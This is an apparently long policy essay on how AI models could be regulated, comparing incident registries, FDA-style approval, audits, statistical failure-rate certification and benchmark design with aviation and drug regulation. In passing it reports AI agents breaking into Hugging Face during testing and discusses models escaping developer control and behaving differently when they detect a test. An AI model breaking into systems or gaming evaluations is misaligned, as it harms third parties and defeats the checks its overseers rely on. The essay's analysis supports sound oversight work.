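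The EU could collect better data because developers have to report to one office and the Commission has published a standard reporting form. The Code of Practice expects each signatory to take incidents into account in its own safety plans. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) observed in February that nothing yet connected the pooled reports to developers' evaluations, whereas such a connection exists for aircraft and medicines.

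### A registry, or the rules that exist

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. Under the proposal, developers would keep such models off outside networks until better methods exist, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do in part. The scientists regard voluntary commitments as insufficient, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Their letter has no legal force, and governments would have to create the body.

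Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who signed it, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the main value would come from sharing information, the way the whole aviation industry learns from each crash. He added that countries could report incidents together without adopting the same regulations.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim is fair as far as enforcement powers go, since the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. The office began using some of those powers within a month. Her claim is weaker when it comes to learning from incidents, because the Act leaves room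 for dispute about whether a breach during testing counts, and other laboratories cannot learn what went wrong from an inquiry into one company's compliance. California's emergency office defends SB 53 on narrower grounds, arguing that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. The signatories partly agree, since the letter calls some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If LeCun is right, that weakens the argument for treating the breaches as early signs of catastrophe, but not the one for a registry.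 The cracked corner of the Comet's cabin was also an engineering failure, and other aircraft manufacturers needed to know about it.

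## Can AI evaluation support a strict regime?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, said that the government might let companies release powerful AI models only when "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by then the government's AI testing agency had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The executive order that followed in June made evaluation voluntary and, by its own terms, created no licensing system.

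The government then stopped a release anyway. When Anthropic widened access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for weeks. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, complains that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks formal approval would be better than such an order, because an agency would have to give technical reasons that companies could challenge.

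A government can already block a model, but it has no agreed test for deciding when it should. People who study AI evaluation disagree about whether such tests are possible, how soon they could be ready, and what to do in the meantime.

### The case for approval

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that AI can follow the path of other fields if evaluators measure what matters in real use, keep revising their measures, and have enough money and institutions to do it. Several of these researchers work for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. In one of their examples, disagreement between early thermometers led scientists to look for a more reliable liquid, and calibrating the instruments taught them what temperature is. Car safety developed in a similar way. Officials first blamed drivers, then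 asked how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later considered pedestrians and cyclists too.

One proposal is for AI evaluators to use the same kind of feedback, in which monitoring results shape later tests. For example, if monitoring shows that people misunderstand working code written by an AI system, the next test should also measure how easy the code is to read. As of December 2023, though, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

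*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes an approval system, based on FAA aircraft certification, for any AI model that needs more than a set amount of computation to train. The developer would need permission before training, partly because someone could steal the model before its release. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment for each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a certificate stating how the company may deploy the model. *Certified Safe* argues that this is practical because few companies build such models and they all follow similar steps. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that such a system would survive legal challenge in the United States and could leave the details to an agency.

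*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, citing a 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell. Nor does anyone have reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement. Computing thresholds also become outdated. A model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The proposal's first recommendation is therefore to improve evaluation.

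### The case against an FDA for AI

Opponents of approval stress the harm caused by delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europe, and took another ten to approve it for high blood pressure. By estimates it cites, delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed when a drug harms people but not when people die waiting for a good one, so they tend to be too cautious. According to the newsletter, a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model is often obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to add little security and harm competition.

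Most of the years it takes to bring a drug to market go into discovering and developing it, so comparing those years with the months a model stays useful overstates the time FDA review takes. *Certified Safe* puts the review itself at 6 to 10 months. Even that would take up between 40% and all of a model's useful life.

Some critics of the AI industry also doubt that the FDA model fits. The AI Now Institute (2024), which does not sell AI, thinks the model works best for particular applications, such as a tool that helps doctors read scans. It calls the challenges for the underlying general AI model "potentially intractable", because evaluators would have to identify every possible harm in advance. Microsoft reaches much the same conclusion by comparing AI with nanotechnology. The same kind of particle poses different risks in a medicine, a phone and a building material, so regulators test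 it mostly where people use it. Microsoft wants tests of both the general model and the finished product, and says that good practice for testing products is less developed.

### Setting a failure rate

Levy and Perl think a strict regime for AI still needs a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. In their scheme, a public authority sets this limit and decides which inputs the system must handle. A statistical tool then estimates whether the system meets the limit, without access to its internal workings. This separates the political decision about how much risk is acceptable from the technical question of whether a system complies.

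A tool called RoMA can be used on systems that classify things. Suppose a car's braking system correctly recognises a pedestrian in a photograph. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of the photograph and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. If these values follow a normal distribution, RoMA can estimate how often that confidence would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the sample. For example, if the values average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error requires 0.50, the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution produces a value that high about once in a billion times.

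This avoids the billions of failure-free hours that direct testing would take, but it depends on the far end of the curve, where the tool has no data. If the true standard deviation is 0.06, the error is only five standard deviations away, and the failure rate is about 3 in 10 million, nearly 300 times higher. Researchers checked RoMA on networks of 300 artificial neurons, far smaller than modern language models but small enough for another program to calculate the exact answer. RoMA came within 1% of it in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values do not always follow a normal distribution, for example when language models read text with typing errors.

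The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, which are among the main worries about the most capable models. It suits a braking system much better than a chatbot, whose input can be anything a person types. A stated limit could still be useful without RoMA. AI tests are easy to repeat, and 3 million runs without a failure would exclude a failure rate above about one in a million, at least for inputs like those in the test.

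### Auditing before the tests exist

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting audits before there are agreed tests. Outside experts with access to confidential information would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Even if nobody agrees on what a good score is, an auditor can find out whether the company ran the test it described on the model it released, and whether it left out bad results.

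They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all developers of the most capable models. They want the leading companies to soon reach the next level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

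Drug and chemical testing offers a precedent for auditing tests before their methods are standardized. The FDA issued its rules for Good Laboratory Practice more than two years before the OECD published its first common test methods. Like those rules, AI audits could catch invented results but could not fix a poorly designed test.

Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways of paying auditors and a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm, the uncertainty and the need for secrecy are high, as in aviation. Private firms, by contrast, check most radio equipment. For AI, Stein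 and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings, which could take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU. Their study describes who does the auditing and does not measure how well it works.

The audits in September's White House accord are voluntary. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, wants audits to be mandatory for every developer of the most capable models, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

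### A product that keeps changing

All of these approaches need a stable system to test. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing the model and the software around it.

Drug regulators have dealt with variable products. German officials, for example, tested diphtheria serum before sale. But serum varied mainly in strength, which a single test could measure, while a new AI model may have abilities that nobody thought to look for. Aircraft are a closer comparison. When Boeing stiffened the 707's tail, it was hard to recognise which changes made the old evidence worthless. AI companies may make such changes every few weeks, whereas Boeing made them every few years.

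Medical software shows how a strict regime handles part of this problem. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared or approved more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. Most of the devices use fixed algorithms that reviewers can examine, and as of April 2026 the agency had authorised none based on generative AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Kim (2026), a legal scholar, thinks the device rules are altogether wrong for medical AI because they rest on showing that a product is equivalent to an existing one.

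A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The agency has also asked the public what should happen when a developer cannot specify future changes at the time of testing, DHInsights reports. Both ideas would rely more on monitoring after release, but the FDA has called its monitoring of devices on the market "inadequate", according to STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026).

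Evaluators could find out how serious the problem is by running the same tests on successive versions of a model. If results for one version usually predicted results for the next, opponents of approval would have a much weaker argument about speed. If minor updates often reversed the results, a certificate would be of little use, even if the test were good.

### Could AI write the standards faster?

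Standards take years to write, and AI systems could do some of the work. AP describes the latest models as independently solving complex, multi-step problems. These models could write test questions, run the same evaluation under hundreds of settings, trace why two laboratories disagree, and draft the text of the standards.

In older fields, the experiments caused much of the delay. ICH had to wait for two-year rat studies, and research aircraft had to find freezing drizzle. An AI evaluation often takes hours or days, so consultation and negotiation probably take up a larger share of the time. Suppose a standard takes three years, one for technical work and two for drafting, comments and votes. If AI made the technical work ten times faster, the standard would still take 2.1 years. AI could also help people read and answer comments, but governments and companies would still need time to decide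 what they can accept.

The AI systems doing this work would also come from the companies whose products the standard would judge, which is a conflict of interest. The international network also found that AI markers tend to be more lenient than human ones. Automation looks more promising for repeating a test than for agreeing on one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, so they can check each new version as it appears.

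Nobody seems to have shown yet that AI has shortened the work of a standards committee. A good demonstration would be for a committee to write a method in a few months with AI's help, and for independent laboratories to then reproduce it.

### From a score to what happens in use

Fracture mechanics lets engineers convert the length of a crack into a number of safe flights, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to convert a score into an amount of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The paper points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

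They suggest a first step, which is to weight each score by how often people make that kind of request:

expected rate of harmful answers = share of such requests the model answers × share of all requests that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests, and violence and extremism made up 0.79%. The formula gives about 11 harmful answers per million requests for self-harm and about 1,500 per million for violence, roughly 140 times as many. The paper gives a higher figure for violence, which does not follow from its own inputs. Even the corrected rate measures harmful answers rather than injuries, because some people who get a harmful answer will ignore it and others could have found the information elsewhere.

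Drug regulators did not wait for a theory of how drugs work, because a randomised trial can show that a drug prevents deaths by measuring the outcome directly. An AI company could do something similar for common harms by giving a new version to a random half of its users and comparing the results. This would not work for the rarest and worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, because nobody could allow them to happen in a trial. For those, evaluators need something like the QT interval, a measurable effect that reliably comes before the harm. They can measure whether a model gives correct answers about dangerous biology, but they do not know how much such answers raise the chance of an attack.

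Companies may already have some of the missing data. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies based safety decisions on internal testing, user logs and feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but records such as user logs could link a test to what happens later.

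ICH's rat study suggests a way to settle the question. Before a model's release, evaluators would write down which problems they expect and how often each will occur. A year later, someone else would compare the predictions with what happened. If the predictions did clearly better than guesses over several releases, that would be the best evidence yet for Weidinger and colleagues' view that an evaluation science is possible. If the predictions kept failing even as the tests improved, regulators would have good reason to rely more on monitoring and on limits on what a model can access.

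### What is the model for?

The FDA approves a drug for a stated disease at a stated dose, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent of either. Weidinger and colleagues note that people also use other products in ways their makers did not intend, but that companies design generative AI to be open-ended.

Regulators do sometimes approve general tools. Many imaging devices reach the American market with very broad stated uses, and their makers generally do not have to show how well the devices work for each clinical task. The FDA instead accepts measurements of image quality. This is practical because a sharper image tends to help with many tasks. Chatbots have no known quality like sharpness that improves performance across tasks. Lee Tiedrich, in OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, describes AI's performance as "jagged", meaning much better in some applications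 than in others.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA drew another answer from the training of doctors. A generative AI device would first be tested on benchmarks, then be shown to work as intended in a clinic, and be monitored afterwards. Medical boards license doctors without listing every patient they will see, but they can assume that someone who handles difficult cases well will also manage easy ones. That assumption is risky for AI, which can do well on hard cases and still fail easy ones.

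A regulator could also define the danger instead of the use. Anthropic has given Congress a draft bill that names three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A model that can break into networks can do so whatever its maker intended, so evaluators can test for that ability before anyone builds a product on the model. This answers much of the AI Now Institute's objection for the named dangers. The approach does not cover dangers that nobody has named, and only 2 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review looked for entirely unforeseen ones.

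Under the bill, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, so the regime would not be strict. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would instead make developers of high-risk systems demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models.

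Testing at the point of release can also come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. The incident supports the idea in *Certified Safe* of a check before training. It also weakens the case for testing only finished products, and more incidents like it would weaken that case further. The case would be stronger if the same model were regularly safe in one product and harmful in another.

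### When a model behaves differently under test

Every approach that relies on pre-release results assumes that a model will behave in use much as it did in testing. Its behavior may differ because test conditions are unlike ordinary use, or because the test contains cues that it is a test. Tiedrich cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, which found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

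Drug researchers faced a version of this problem with people, so patients in their trials usually do not know whether they received the drug. Contaminated heparin passed its official test until regulators measured a property that distinguished the contaminant from heparin. AI evaluators can likewise make tests look more like ordinary use, compare the results with records of real use, and examine a model's internal workings as well as its output.

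The comparison with heparin has a limit, because heparin's contaminant could not adjust to the new test. AI developers, however, train models repeatedly and might train one, even by accident, to do well on whatever check they apply. It would be reassuring if test results closely matched what monitoring found in use, across many models and over several years. If the gap between the two grew as models became more capable, it would undermine approval, statistical certificates and much of what auditors could say.

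### Who gains from sharing results?

Drug companies had a reason to contribute to ICH's rat study because they all had to satisfy the same regulators. AI developers share no such requirement. Li and colleagues cite evidence that companies rarely share their internal evaluation tools, and some of the benchmark developers they interviewed did not know whether anyone used their work.

Sharing can also spoil an AI test, because published questions can end up in training data, a problem that rat studies don't have. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and a series of benchmarks. When the simulated evaluator kept its questions and their weighting secret, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They present the simulation as a way to generate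 hypotheses, not as a forecast. They also observe that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep information reliable in clinical trials and aviation in a way that private incentives do not.

Smaller companies would probably gain most from common tests, since, as Microsoft points out, many of them cannot afford to develop their own. Opponents of requiring approval reply that large companies cope with paperwork more easily. Both can be right, because a small company could save money by using a shared test and still have to pay for a long review.

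Companies could share results without sharing the questions, and people can observe whether they do so voluntarily. If leading developers published their failed tests and let competitors repeat them, the case for compulsory disclosure would weaken. If they kept these results private even when the law protected them from punishment for reporting, it would be hard to argue that a voluntary system could produce the evidence a regulator needs.
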